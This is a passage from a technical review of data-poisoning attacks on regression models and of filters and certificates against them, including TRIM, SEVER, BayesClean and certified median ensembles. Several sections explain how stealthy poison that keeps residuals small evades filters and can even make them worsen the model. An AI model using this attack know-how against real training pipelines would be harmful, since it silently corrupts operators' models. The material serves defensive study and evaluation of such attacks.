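| Direction of the step | With twenty useful features and every record altered, the directed step adds 80% to the MSE and the error-maximising step 40% | No direct comparison after retraining | Calculation only |
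| Control of labels | A false label can create a much larger mismatch than a small change in features | Attacks with false labels often double the MSE or worse, but refining those labels doesn't always help | Strong that false labels do harm, weak on how much they add |
| Number of steps | No effect with one output, apart from PGD's random start | Fowl and colleagues' poison cut image classifiers' accuracy to 76% with one step and 6% with 250 | Strong for images, missing for regression |
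| Match of the surrogate | A closer match should do more damage | Substitute data gave 0.48 to 1.78 times the MSE in tests by Jagielski and colleagues | Moderate: real regression data, but few runs |
| Regularisation | Ridge protects columns that vary little, but can worsen attacks that flatten the line | A penalty tuned on trusted data protected classifiers, while ridge tuned on poisoned data still lost much of its accuracy | Moderate for classifiers, weak for regression |

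## Can poisoned records be found and removed?

A ridge penalty limits a model's weights but doesn't identify the poisoned records that distorted them. A defender can instead try to find those records and remove them before training the final model. Most filters for regression look for records that the model fits badly, on the assumption that poison must lie far from the clean data to do much harm.

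### TRIM on five phone users

Jagielski and colleagues published a filter called TRIM together with their attacks. The defender has to tell TRIM how many records are poisoned, which also fixes the number of clean records, n. TRIM then works as follows:

1. Choose n records at random and fit the model to them.
2. Compute the residual of every record, including those left out.
3. Keep the n records with the smallest residuals and refit the model.
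4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the training loss stops changing.

As an example, the attacker has added a fifth user, E, to the phone data from the first section, at 300 metres with a false loss of 11. TRIM should therefore keep four of the five records. The table shows the size of each residual for two possible random starts.

| User | Distance (metres) | Path loss (bels) | Start without A | Start without A, after refitting | Start without D |
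|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 11 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 100 | 12 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 300 | 13 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| D | 300 | 14 | 1.33 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| E (false) | 300 | 11 | 1.67 | 2.50 | 1.00 |

If TRIM's random starting subset leaves out A, user E has the largest residual, so TRIM drops E and adds A back. Refitting then gives the original clean line, and the MSE on the four clean test users returns to 0.25.

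If TRIM starts by leaving out D, the line passes through 12 bels at 300 metres, halfway between C and E. D then has the largest residual, so TRIM leaves it out again and stops. The test MSE is 1.47, about twice the 0.72 with no defence. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that TRIM may stop at a local optimum. A defender can run it from several starts and keep the result with the lowest training loss. In this example, the correct result has the lowest training MSE, 0.25 compared with 0.63.

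In the 2018 tests, with poisoning rates of up to 20%, TRIM kept the MSE of ridge regression and LASSO within 1% of the unpoisoned value or below it. For LASSO on house prices, the MSE was 6% lower than the unpoisoned value, perhaps because TRIM also removed some unusual but genuine sales. Running TRIM on the house data took about 0.02 seconds.

Older methods did much worse. For ridge regression on house prices, the attack multiplied the MSE by about 60. RANSAC, which fits models to random samples and rejects any model that leaves too many outliers, reduced this to 4.66 times the original. RONI, which drops records that seem to make the model worse on a small validation sample, raised the poisoned model's MSE by another 18%.

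Jagielski and colleagues attribute these failures to their poisoned records being inliers, which resemble the real data. But TRIM can only remove records with large residuals, so its success suggests that the poisoned records were not inliers. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also say that a defence can detect the 2018 attacks by rejecting extreme values.

### Guessing how much poison there is

In practice, a defender doesn't know how many records are poisoned. Müller and colleagues added 4% poison to each of three data sets and ran TRIM with assumed poisoning rates from 0 to 10%. The test error was lowest when the assumed rate was correct. A lower assumed rate left poison in the data, while a higher one removed useful genuine records.

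Their own defence, iTrim, runs TRIM at several assumed poisoning rates and compares the training losses. The loss falls steeply while each increase in the rate removes more poison, then almost levels off. iTrim chooses the first rate at which the loss falls by less than a set threshold from one rate to the next. The defender must supply that threshold and a maximum poisoning rate, but can safely overestimate the maximum.

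On the warfarin data with 2% poison, iTrim reduced the median of the models' mean absolute errors from 11.07 to 8.51, almost the clean value of 8.49. Across all 26 data sets, it did better than a version of TRIM with the poisoning rate fixed at 14%. But iTrim's rule for selecting the rate, as printed, can't select zero, because it compares each rate with the one before it and the first rate has none before it. iTrim therefore removes a few records even from clean data.

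The threshold also limits what iTrim can detect. Müller and colleagues set it to 0.001, and most of their clean models had an MSE of about 0.003. iTrim can therefore miss poison that adds less than 0.001 to the training loss, even though 0.001 is about a third of those models' error. Their Flip attack adds far more because its labels are badly wrong.

Proda, Wen and colleagues' defence, draws many small groups of records at random, so that at least one group almost certainly contains no poison. It fits a line to each group, finds the n records closest to that line and refits the model to them. It then keeps the set with the lowest MSE. The defender must choose the group size and assume a poisoning rate, for which Wen and colleagues suggest 20% as a worst case.

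Each group needs at least one more record than there are features, and the number of groups needed grows very quickly with group size. If 20% of the data is poisoned, a group of g records has a 0.8ᵍ chance of being free of poison. To have a 99.999% chance of drawing at least one clean group, the defender needs about 38 groups of 6 records, or about 807,000 groups of 50. The full house data have 275 features and would require more than 10²⁷ groups. Wen and colleagues tested Proda on only the first five features.

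The accuracy figures reported for Proda are also hard to interpret. On bike-sharing data, the MSE after Proda was about 10⁻¹⁹, compared with 0.015 for the clean data. No model predicts new bike rentals that precisely, so this figure must measure the fit to the records that Proda kept. A filter can improve that fit by discarding any records the model fits poorly, whether or not they are poisoned.

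### Limiting the influence of a record

Huber regression keeps every record but reduces the influence of large residuals. For a residual r and a threshold k, its loss is

r² if |r| is at most k, and 2k|r| − k² otherwise

Beyond the threshold k, the loss grows linearly, so a record that is 6 away from the prediction pulls on the fit no harder than one that is k away. In the earlier example, adding one record at (3, −3) to 100 clean records raised the clean MSE by 12%. With k set to 1.35 standard deviations of the noise, the same record would raise it by only about 0.3%.

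The defender has to choose k, but doesn't need to know how much poison there is. A record's pull on a weight is its capped residual multiplied by its feature value, which Huber loss doesn't limit, so an extreme feature value can still give a record a strong pull. This may explain why Huber regression withstood 2% Flip poison in the warfarin test, but had more than three times the error of the poisoned ridge model on house prices. Flip keeps the features of real records, whereas the optimised attack pushes features to their limits. The house data also contained much more poison.

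Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, point to another weakness of methods that react only to large losses. Poisoned records that all pull the same way can drag the model so far towards them that they end up with lower losses than the real data. Their defence, SEVER, therefore looks at the direction in which each record pulls:

1. Fit the model to all the records.
2. For each record, compute the gradient of its loss with respect to the weights. For linear regression, this is the residual multiplied by the features.
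3. Subtract the average gradient and find the direction in which the gradients vary most.
4. Score each record by the square of its gradient's length along that direction.
5. Remove some of the records with the highest scores and start again. Stop when the total score is low enough.

Suppose the attacker adds five copies of the record at (3, −3) to the 100 clean ones. The copies' residuals lie about 5 standard deviations from the average clean residual. If the clean features are normally distributed, the slope component of the copies' gradients lies about 12 standard deviations from the clean average. The copies stand out more there because their features are extreme as well as their labels.

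Diakonikolas and colleagues tested SEVER on a linear regression predicting how strongly drug candidates affect proteins. With 10% poison, SEVER's test MSE was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for other defences and 1.23 without poison. The attack or the filtering therefore still caused more than a tenth of the error. The defender must supply a limit on the spread of clean records' gradients or, in the version Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested, the number of records to remove.

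### Using a few trusted records

A small set of verified records gives the defender something that the attacker hasn't touched. Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018), in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, use such a set to find false labels. Their method, DUTI, looks for the smallest changes to the training labels that would make the retrained model agree with the trusted records. For regression, it minimises

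error on the trusted records + error on the relabelled training records + γ · (average size of the label changes)

The last term keeps most labels unchanged. DUTI starts with the largest γ that changes any label, then repeatedly halves γ until it has flagged more records than an expert has time to check. The expert receives a ranked list of the flagged records with a suggested label for each. For kernel ridge regression, the problem has a single best solution that can be found efficiently.

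The trusted records that DUTI uses can be too few to train a model on, and they don't have to be a random sample. They help most with systematic errors, which are hard to spot because the false records are consistent with each other. However, DUTI changes only labels. Zhang and colleagues expect the method to extend easily to false features but do not test this.

### Why small changes to many records are hard to filter

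The gradient-sign step leaves labels unchanged and moves each feature by at most ε, so it may not produce large residuals. Nobody appears to have tested these filters on this kind of poison in a regression model. The 5G study tested only detectors trained on examples of the same attack, so the argument below is based on calculation.

The earlier model has twenty equally useful features, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 and an ε of 0.1. The step changes the mismatch between a record's features and its label by 0.45, which is less than one standard deviation of the noise. If the attacker alters 10% of the records and the defender knows this figure exactly, TRIM removes the 10% with the largest residuals.

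| Records removed | Share that the attacker altered |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 10% |
| Chosen by residual, after the error-maximising step | 36% |
| Chosen by residual, after the directed step | 21% |

Most of the removed records would be clean, and most of the altered ones would stay. SEVER would have a similar problem, because the average gradient after an error-maximising step differs from the clean average by only about three quarters of a standard deviation along the direction of the attack.

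When the attacker alters only 10% of the records, the clean MSE rises by about 1% or less, so missing this poison does little harm. The attack becomes serious when the attacker alters nearly all the records, but then there is no clean majority for a filter to identify. A directed step on every record raises the clean MSE by 80% but leaves the training residuals unchanged, so a filter based on residuals or training loss cannot detect it.

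A trusted set would reveal this attack easily. The poisoned model's predictions are too low by 0.45 on average. With twenty trusted records, the average error would normally vary by only about 0.11, so the offset would be about four times that. The defender could then reject the whole batch, even without knowing which records the attacker altered.

Comparing new records with older, clean ones could also reveal poisoning. With 1,000 clean records and 1,000 altered ones, the original model's average prediction is 0.45 higher on the altered batch, about ten times the normal sampling variation. This test would miss the error-maximising step, because that step raises about half the predictions and lowers the other half. It could also raise false alarms when conditions have changed.

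### An attack that limits its own visibility

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues built an attack on the same weakness, although it uses hypergradients and changes both features and labels. They argue that earlier attacks are unrealistic because a defender who notices poison may discard the whole training set. Their attacker therefore maximises

α · (error on clean validation data) − (1 − α) · (risk of detection)

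The stealth weight α ranges from 0 to 1. A higher α means less stealth, despite the name, and at α = 1 the attacker cares only about damage.

The attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence, so the risk function has to stand in for filters in general. It starts from the clean regression line and σ, the standard deviation of the clean residuals. It then measures the poisoned records' squared error against two copies of the line, one shifted up by σ and the other shifted down by σ, and multiplies the two errors. For a single record at a vertical distance d from the clean line, the risk is proportional to

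(d² − σ²)²

The risk is zero for a record exactly one standard deviation above or below the line. Compared with a record on the line, the risk is nine times as high at two standard deviations and 64 times as high at three. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues describe the function as penalising records near the one-standard-deviation bounds, but by their formula the risk is lowest there.

The formula multiplies two averages over a batch of records. As a side effect, it assigns a lower risk to batches that push the model in one direction, which is also an effective way to do damage. The risk is zero if all the records lie on the same side of the line, but if half lie one standard deviation above it and half lie one below, the risk is four times that of records on the line.

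The two parts of the objective can differ greatly in size, so Carnerero-Cano and colleagues divide each by a reference value. With this rescaling, the poison moves gradually inwards as α falls. Without it, the poison in a synthetic example jumped from far outside the clean data at α = 1 to well inside them at α = 0.6, because the risk term dominated.

### How a filter can make things worse

Such poison can be hard for a filter to detect by its residuals. Suppose the attacker adds 48 records to the 100 clean ones, each with a feature of 1.04 and a label 0.5 (one standard deviation of the noise) below the clean line. The poisoned records pull the fitted line halfway towards them, which shrinks their residuals to 0.25, smaller than those of most clean records. The clean MSE rises by 12%.

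Even when TRIM is given the exact number of poisoned records, 48, it removes 48 clean records and keeps all the poisoned ones. The refitted line moves even closer to the poisoned records, and the clean MSE rises to about 40% above its original value. Huber regression, with the threshold used earlier, also does worse than ordinary least squares. It reduces the weight of clean records with large residuals but leaves the poisoned records at full weight, and the MSE rises by about 15%. SEVER has little basis for detecting the poisoned records because their gradients are only about half the typical size of clean ones.

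Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found the same pattern in a synthetic example with one feature. TRIM was given the number of poisoned records but started to miss some of them once they made up more than about 24% of the data. In another example, limiting how extreme the poisoned records could be caused TRIM to remove several clean records and no poisoned ones. The resulting regression line was further from the line fitted to clean data than the line fitted without TRIM was.

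### Results on four data sets

Their main experiments used four data sets, split at random ten times into training, validation and test records.

| Data set | What the model predicts | Training records | Features | Models attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | Interest rate | 3,361 | 88 | Linear, neural network |
| Heart Disease | Measure of heart disease | 1,599 | 28 | Linear, neural network |
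| Boston Housing | House price | 253 | 13 | Linear |
| Appliances | Energy use | 9,868 | 16 | Linear |

The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 32 and 8 units. The attacker replaced up to 45% of the training records. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues measured each defence by its gain, the percentage by which it lowered the poisoned model's test error. A negative gain means that the defence raised the error.

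Without a defence, the test error rose with α, so stealthier poison did less damage. But the defences protected the linear models poorly against it. At α = 0.1, where stealth dominates, most defences had a negative gain. Even at α = 1, some helped only when the poison was below about 15% of the data and did harm above that. Huber regression did badly at every α on all the data sets except Appliances. On the loan data, the defences generally did worse for the neural network than for the linear model.

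Some of the negative gains at low poisoning rates may come from the number of records the filters were set to remove. TRIM, SEVER and Proda take this number as an input, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set it to 40% of the data in every test. When only 5% of the data was poisoned, the filters therefore had to remove clean records amounting to at least 35% of the data. On Boston Housing, removing 40% would leave only about 150 training records.

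Removing 40% of the records is about right when 40% are poisoned, so the setting can't explain the failures at high poisoning rates. The filters should have done best at those rates, but they generally did worse. More likely, as Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest, the poison shifts the model until clean records have the larger errors.

Two other comparisons seem unfair to the defences. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues ran Proda with groups of five records to save time, although it needs groups of at least 14 for Boston Housing and 89 for the loan data. DUTI did well on most of the data sets but poorly on Boston Housing, where it had only eight trusted records for 13 features, compared with 101 trusted records on the loan data.

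### BayesClean

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also propose a defence, BayesClean, which needs neither a poisoning rate nor trusted records. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which estimates a range of plausible weights instead of a single set. For each record, the model gives a predicted label and a predictive variance:

predictive variance = estimated noise + uncertainty about the weights

BayesClean accepts a record if its label is within 0.5 predictive standard deviations of the prediction, flags it for inspection between 0.5 and 1.5, and rejects it beyond that. In the experiments, it also rejected the flagged records. Both limits were the same for every data set and poisoning rate. Poison that is inconsistent with the clean data should increase the estimated noise, which widens the accepted band, so the filter doesn't have to remove a fixed number of records.

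In the synthetic example, BayesClean filtered out the poison at a 30% poisoning rate, where TRIM failed. On the four real data sets with linear models, it helped more consistently than TRIM, SEVER and Proda. It matched them at low poisoning rates and did better than most defences once the rate exceeded about 20% to 30%, including against stealthy attacks.

The results for neural networks were weaker. BayesClean was competitive in most cases, particularly against large amounts of stealthy poison, but negative gains show that networks are harder to defend. This is probably because the filter uses a linear model to assess records, and genuine records can lie far from the linear prediction if the true relationship is curved.

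BayesClean also removes more data than its description suggests. If the noise is normally distributed, it would discard 62% of clean records, because only 38% lie within half a standard deviation of the prediction. The printed rule differs from the description. It compares the absolute value of the label with the absolute value of the prediction plus half a standard deviation, so it would accept a label of −2 where the model predicts +2. This is presumably a misprint, but it leaves some doubt about which rule produced the results.

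If BayesClean works as described, it would narrowly succeed in removing the 48 poisoned records in the example, but it would barely correct the line. The poison fits so well that the estimated noise falls from 0.50 to 0.46. BayesClean then accepts only records within 0.23 of the line, which excludes the poison at 0.25. But the clean records that remain are those closest to the poisoned line, so refitting the line to them hardly moves it.

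| Defence | Poisoned records kept | Rise in clean MSE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 12% |
| Huber regression | 48 | 15% |
| TRIM, with the correct number | 48 | 40% |
| BayesClean, one pass | 0 | 10% |

BayesClean does best in this example mainly because it avoids doing harm. Finding every poisoned record isn't enough if the filter uses the poisoned model to decide which clean records to keep. Running the filter several times might help, since each pass would start from a slightly better line.

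### Is stealth worth the cost?

In the same example, an attacker needs 48 hidden records, or 32% of the training set, to do as much harm as the single obvious record at (3, −3). The next table compares the two kinds of poison when the attacker adds more records, placing the hidden ones at whichever single feature value does the most damage.

| Records added to 100 clean ones | Poisoning fraction | Rise in clean MSE, hidden records | Rise in clean MSE, obvious records |
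|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.25% | 12% |
| 25 | 20% | 6% | 735% |
| 82 | 45% | 20% | 1,140% |

The single hidden record in the top row would need a feature of about 10, which would itself look suspicious.

At 20%, the obvious attack does more damage on average unless the defender catches it more than 99% of the time. So an attacker who only wants to cause a large error, and loses nothing by getting caught, has little reason to hide. Many operators may not filter their data, and the tests at α = 1 suggest that some filters would fail anyway.

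But an average over successes and failures doesn't account for how long the damage lasts. An operator would soon notice a model with eight times its normal error and withdraw it, whereas a 6% increase in error could persist for years. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' objection is therefore most convincing for attackers who want lasting damage and control a large share of the data, such as someone who has broken into a fleet of identical sensors. A single hospital that contributes 2% of a medical data set could do very little harm with hidden records.

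Their objection is also a good reason for researchers to change how they test defences. TRIM and iTrim came close to full recovery against poison with badly wrong labels, which is the easiest kind to find by residual. Those tests don't measure how well a filter works against an attacker who keeps the residuals small.

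## Can the damage be bounded in advance?

A defence that does well against known attacks can fail against a new one, as the stealthy attack of Carnerero-Cano and colleagues showed. A guarantee, also called a certificate, covers every attack within a stated budget, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet. The budget limits how many records the attacker can change, how far each one can move, or both.

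### Why least squares has no guarantee

Ordinary least squares offers no such guarantee if the attacker can add even one record with unlimited values. In the earlier example with 100 clean records and a slope of 1, adding a record with a feature of 3 and a label of y changes the slope by

3 · (y − 3) / 110

An attacker can produce any slope by choosing the label of one record. A label of about −70 changes the slope from 1 to −1, and a label of about −3,700 changes it to −100. Restricting features and labels to fixed ranges limits the effect of one record, but the limit depends on those ranges and on the clean data.

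### TRIM's theorem

Jagielski and colleagues proved a bound for their filter, TRIM. Let n be the number of clean records and ρ the number of poisoned records divided by n. If ρ is below 1, there is a group of (1 − ρ)n clean records for which

MSE on the group ≤ clean training loss / (1 − ρ)

The clean training loss is the loss of a model trained on the clean records alone. For ridge regression and LASSO, it includes the penalty.

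For least squares, the proof is short. TRIM looks for the n records that a single model can fit with the smallest total squared error. The n clean records are one candidate set, so the best set has a total no larger than theirs. The best set contains at most ρn poisoned records and therefore at least (1 − ρ)n clean ones. The squared errors of those clean records can't add up to more than the set's total, and dividing by their number gives the bound.

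With a poisoning fraction p of 20%, there is one poisoned record for every four clean ones, so ρ is 0.25. The theorem then guarantees an MSE of at most 1.33 times the clean training loss on 75% of the clean records. Jagielski and colleagues give a factor of 1.25 for 20% poisoning, by which they mean 20 poisoned records per 100 clean ones, or a p of about 17%.

The theorem applies only to the best possible choice of records, which TRIM may not find. In the earlier example with five phone users, ρ is 0.25 and the clean training loss is also 0.25, so the MSE on three of the four clean users should be at most 0.33. But when TRIM starts by leaving out user D, it converges to a line whose MSE is 0.5 even on the three clean users it fits best.

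Even if TRIM found the best set of records, a quarter of the clean records would still be uncovered, and the error on those has no limit. Suppose 75 real users are 100 metres from the antenna and 25 are 300 metres away. The attacker adds 25 false records at 300 metres, all with a path loss of 1,000 bels. The false records are identical, while the real losses at 300 metres vary a little, so the best 100 records are the 75 real ones at 100 metres and the 25 false ones. A line fitted to these is accurate for the nearby users, as the theorem guarantees, but wrong by almost 1,000 bels for everyone at 300 metres. Jagielski and colleagues argue that the error on the covered records should be close to the error on all the clean records if ρ is small enough, but this doesn't follow when the attacker can influence which records TRIM leaves out.

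### Certified regression

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, bound individual predictions instead of an average error. They rely on a difference between the mean and the median. Changing one value can move a mean anywhere, but an attacker needs to change about half the values to do the same to a median. Their basic method works as follows:

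1. Use a fixed rule to divide the training records among an odd number of models, T, so that each record goes to only one model.
2. Train each model on its own part of the data, with a fixed random seed so that the same records always produce the same model.
3. Use the median of the T predictions as the final prediction.
4. Count how many models an attacker would have to corrupt to push the median out of an allowed interval.

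For an upper limit, the number of changes that the prediction is certain to withstand is

R = (number of predictions at or below the limit) − (T + 1) / 2

For example, nine models predict path losses of 12.1, 12.2, 12.3, 12.4, 12.5, 12.6, 12.7, 12.9 and 13.4 bels for one user, and the operator can tolerate anything from 12 to 13. The median is 12.5. Eight predictions are at or below 13, and the median stays at or below 13 as long as at least five predictions do, so R is 8 − 5 = 3 for the upper limit. All nine are at or above 12, so R is 9 − 5 = 4 for the lower limit. The smaller number applies, so the median stays within the tolerated range after any three changes, however extreme.

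Adding or deleting a record counts as one change. Altering a record counts as two, because the rule may assign the new version to a different model.

Nine models can withstand at most four changes. To withstand 100, the operator needs at least 201 models, each trained on only about 0.5% of the data. Hammoudeh and Lowd found that training on such small parts can make predictions much less accurate.

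Researchers improved the guarantees by letting models share data and by giving extra credit to models that no single change can corrupt. To identify those models, they retrained each one with every record left out in turn, which tests only deletions. The result is still useful against an attacker who only adds records, because deleting the added records would restore the clean training set. The clean ensemble's prediction must therefore lie in the interval guaranteed under deletions.

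In their tests, a prediction counted as certified if it was guaranteed to stay within 15% of the true value for house prices in Ames, Iowa, or within three years for life expectancy. The version that tests only deletions certified half of the predictions on both data sets against changes to up to 1% of the training records, or about 26 records. Another method predicts the median label of the most similar training records and covers both additions and deletions. It certified 30% of the house price predictions against changes to 4% of the records. The remaining predictions have no guarantee at that level, though they are not necessarily vulnerable.

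### Fitting curves with false labels

*Robust Nonparametric Regression under Poisoning Attack* (Zhao and Wan, 2023) studies nonparametric regression, which estimates a curve without assuming a formula for it. A common method predicts the label at a point by averaging the labels of nearby records, so a single false label can make the prediction arbitrarily wrong. The paper assumes an attacker who can replace up to q of the N training labels with any values but can't alter the features.

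The first estimator replaces the local average with a fit that uses Huber loss. It works if false labels are a minority around every point, so an attacker does the most damage by concentrating them in a small area, as in the TRIM example. In one simulation with 10,000 records, each prediction depended on about 1,000 of them. The estimator withstood 500 false labels split between two places, but 2,000 produced large spikes in the curve.

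The second estimator removes these spikes by finding the closest curve whose slope never exceeds a set limit. With d features, and apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the poison then adds no more to the squared error than

(q / N)^((d + 2) / (d + 1))

Zhao and Wan also prove that no method can achieve a substantially better rate. With one feature, the exponent is 1.5, so doubling the share of false labels multiplies this part of the error by about 2.8. As the number of features grows, the exponent approaches 1.

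The missing constants depend on the noise, the steepness of the true curve and how evenly the records are spread, so an operator can't use the formula to calculate a maximum error for a particular data set. The second estimator also takes too much computation for tables with many columns.

### When every record moves a little

These three guarantees don't help against a gradient-sign step on nearly every record. TRIM's theorem requires more clean records than poisoned ones. Certified regression treats a change of 10⁻¹⁰ like the replacement of a whole record, so slightly altering one record in each part of the data exhausts the budget. Zhao and Wan's bound assumes an attacker who changes only labels, and it becomes uninformative when q is close to N.

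If the attacker alters only 10% of the records, TRIM's theorem applies, but its factor of 1.125 allows a 12.5% rise, far more than the rise of about 1% or less that such a step causes without any defence.

A useful bound for this kind of poison has to depend on the size of the changes. Chao and Dobriban (2023), in *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift*, derive one for an attacker who can shift every label but not the features. The root mean square of the shifts can be at most ε. For least squares, the worst possible prediction error is exactly

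(ε + σ√(k/n))²

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, k the number of fitted parameters and n the number of records. Prediction error here means the average squared gap between the fitted and true lines at the training features, so it doesn't include the noise in new labels.

Chao and Dobriban also prove that no method has a lower worst-case error than least squares when the attacker shifts all the labels slightly. A single extreme record can ruin least squares, so medians and filters are better suited to attacks that change a few records a lot.

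Their result also covers gradient-sign poisoning that applies the directed step to every record. Adding the same change to every record's features has the same effect on a linear model as shifting all the labels the opposite way. In the earlier example with twenty useful features and a step of 0.1, the equivalent label shift is 0.45. With 1,000 records, the formula gives a worst-case error of about 0.27 for shifts of that size, and the directed step alone causes an error of 0.20. No fitting method can prevent this, because the altered records look exactly like clean records from a line with a different intercept.

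The result doesn't cover the error-maximising step, which moves the features of different records in different directions. A general bound on feature changes is harder to obtain, partly because of the nearly identical columns that Li and colleagues warned about.

### Following the weights through training

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) bounds the effect of changes to both features and labels, and its method also works for neural networks. The user sets limits on the changes to features (ε) and labels (ν), and on the number of altered records in each training batch. At every step of gradient descent, the method calculates the lowest and highest value that each weight could reach under any permitted attack. The final ranges contain every model the attacker could produce, so an upper bound on the test error within those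 ranges also bounds the damage.

A model with one weight shows how this works and why the bounds tend to be loose. The model's prediction is the weight times the feature. It trains on two records, one with a feature and label of 1 and the other with a feature and label of 2. The weight starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and the attacker can change each feature by up to 0.1.

| Training step | Weight with clean data | Certified range | Range the attacker can reach |
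|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.47 to 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.68 to 0.83 | 0.73 to 0.76 |

The method finds the worst case for each part of the calculation separately, as if the attacker could raise a feature in one part and lower the same feature in another. The certified range always contains the real one, but it is already five times as wide after two training steps and can become too wide to be useful as training continues.

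Sosnin and colleagues tested the method on household electricity data, using a network with one hidden layer of 50 units. They still obtained informative bounds on the MSE when the attacker could alter every record, so the method can cover gradient-sign poisoning of a whole data set. The bounds loosened as either limit increased, and were looser for larger networks. When the limits on features and labels were equal, changes to features loosened the bounds more than changes to labels did, because features affect both the predictions and the gradients computed from them.

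Getting useful bounds often required larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. For records whose values have no limit, the method works only if the operator also caps each record's gradient during training, which ordinary least squares doesn't do.

The guarantee also assumes that the attacker can't affect the starting weights, the order of the records or the training settings. An operator who chooses a ridge penalty by cross-validation on poisoned data violates the last assumption, because the poison can change the penalty.

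*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) calculates tighter ranges by treating the whole training process as one optimisation problem. In a small classification example with 128 records and one false label, this reduced the total width of the weight ranges from 340 to 15, but took 54 minutes instead of about two seconds. The paper also compares the faster method with an ensemble of 3,000 classifiers trained on separate parts of a handwritten-digit dataset. The ensemble gave stronger guarantees against false labels in every test, but took about 20 hours to train and certify, while the faster method took a few seconds.

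Other recent work extends certificates to new settings. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) considers models that keep learning from new data while an attacker watches and adapts. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) uses the weight ranges of Sosnin and colleagues to bound a model's error on new data. It describes the simple interval calculations behind those ranges as generally loose.

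A certificate is more useful before a model is trained than afterward, when an operator with a clean test set can measure the error directly. The operator can calculate the certificate on older, clean data to compare batch sizes or models and estimate how much accuracy an attacker could destroy. The electricity experiment compares the certified bounds with the clean model's error, not with the results of real attacks, so it doesn't show how far such an estimate would exceed the actual damage.
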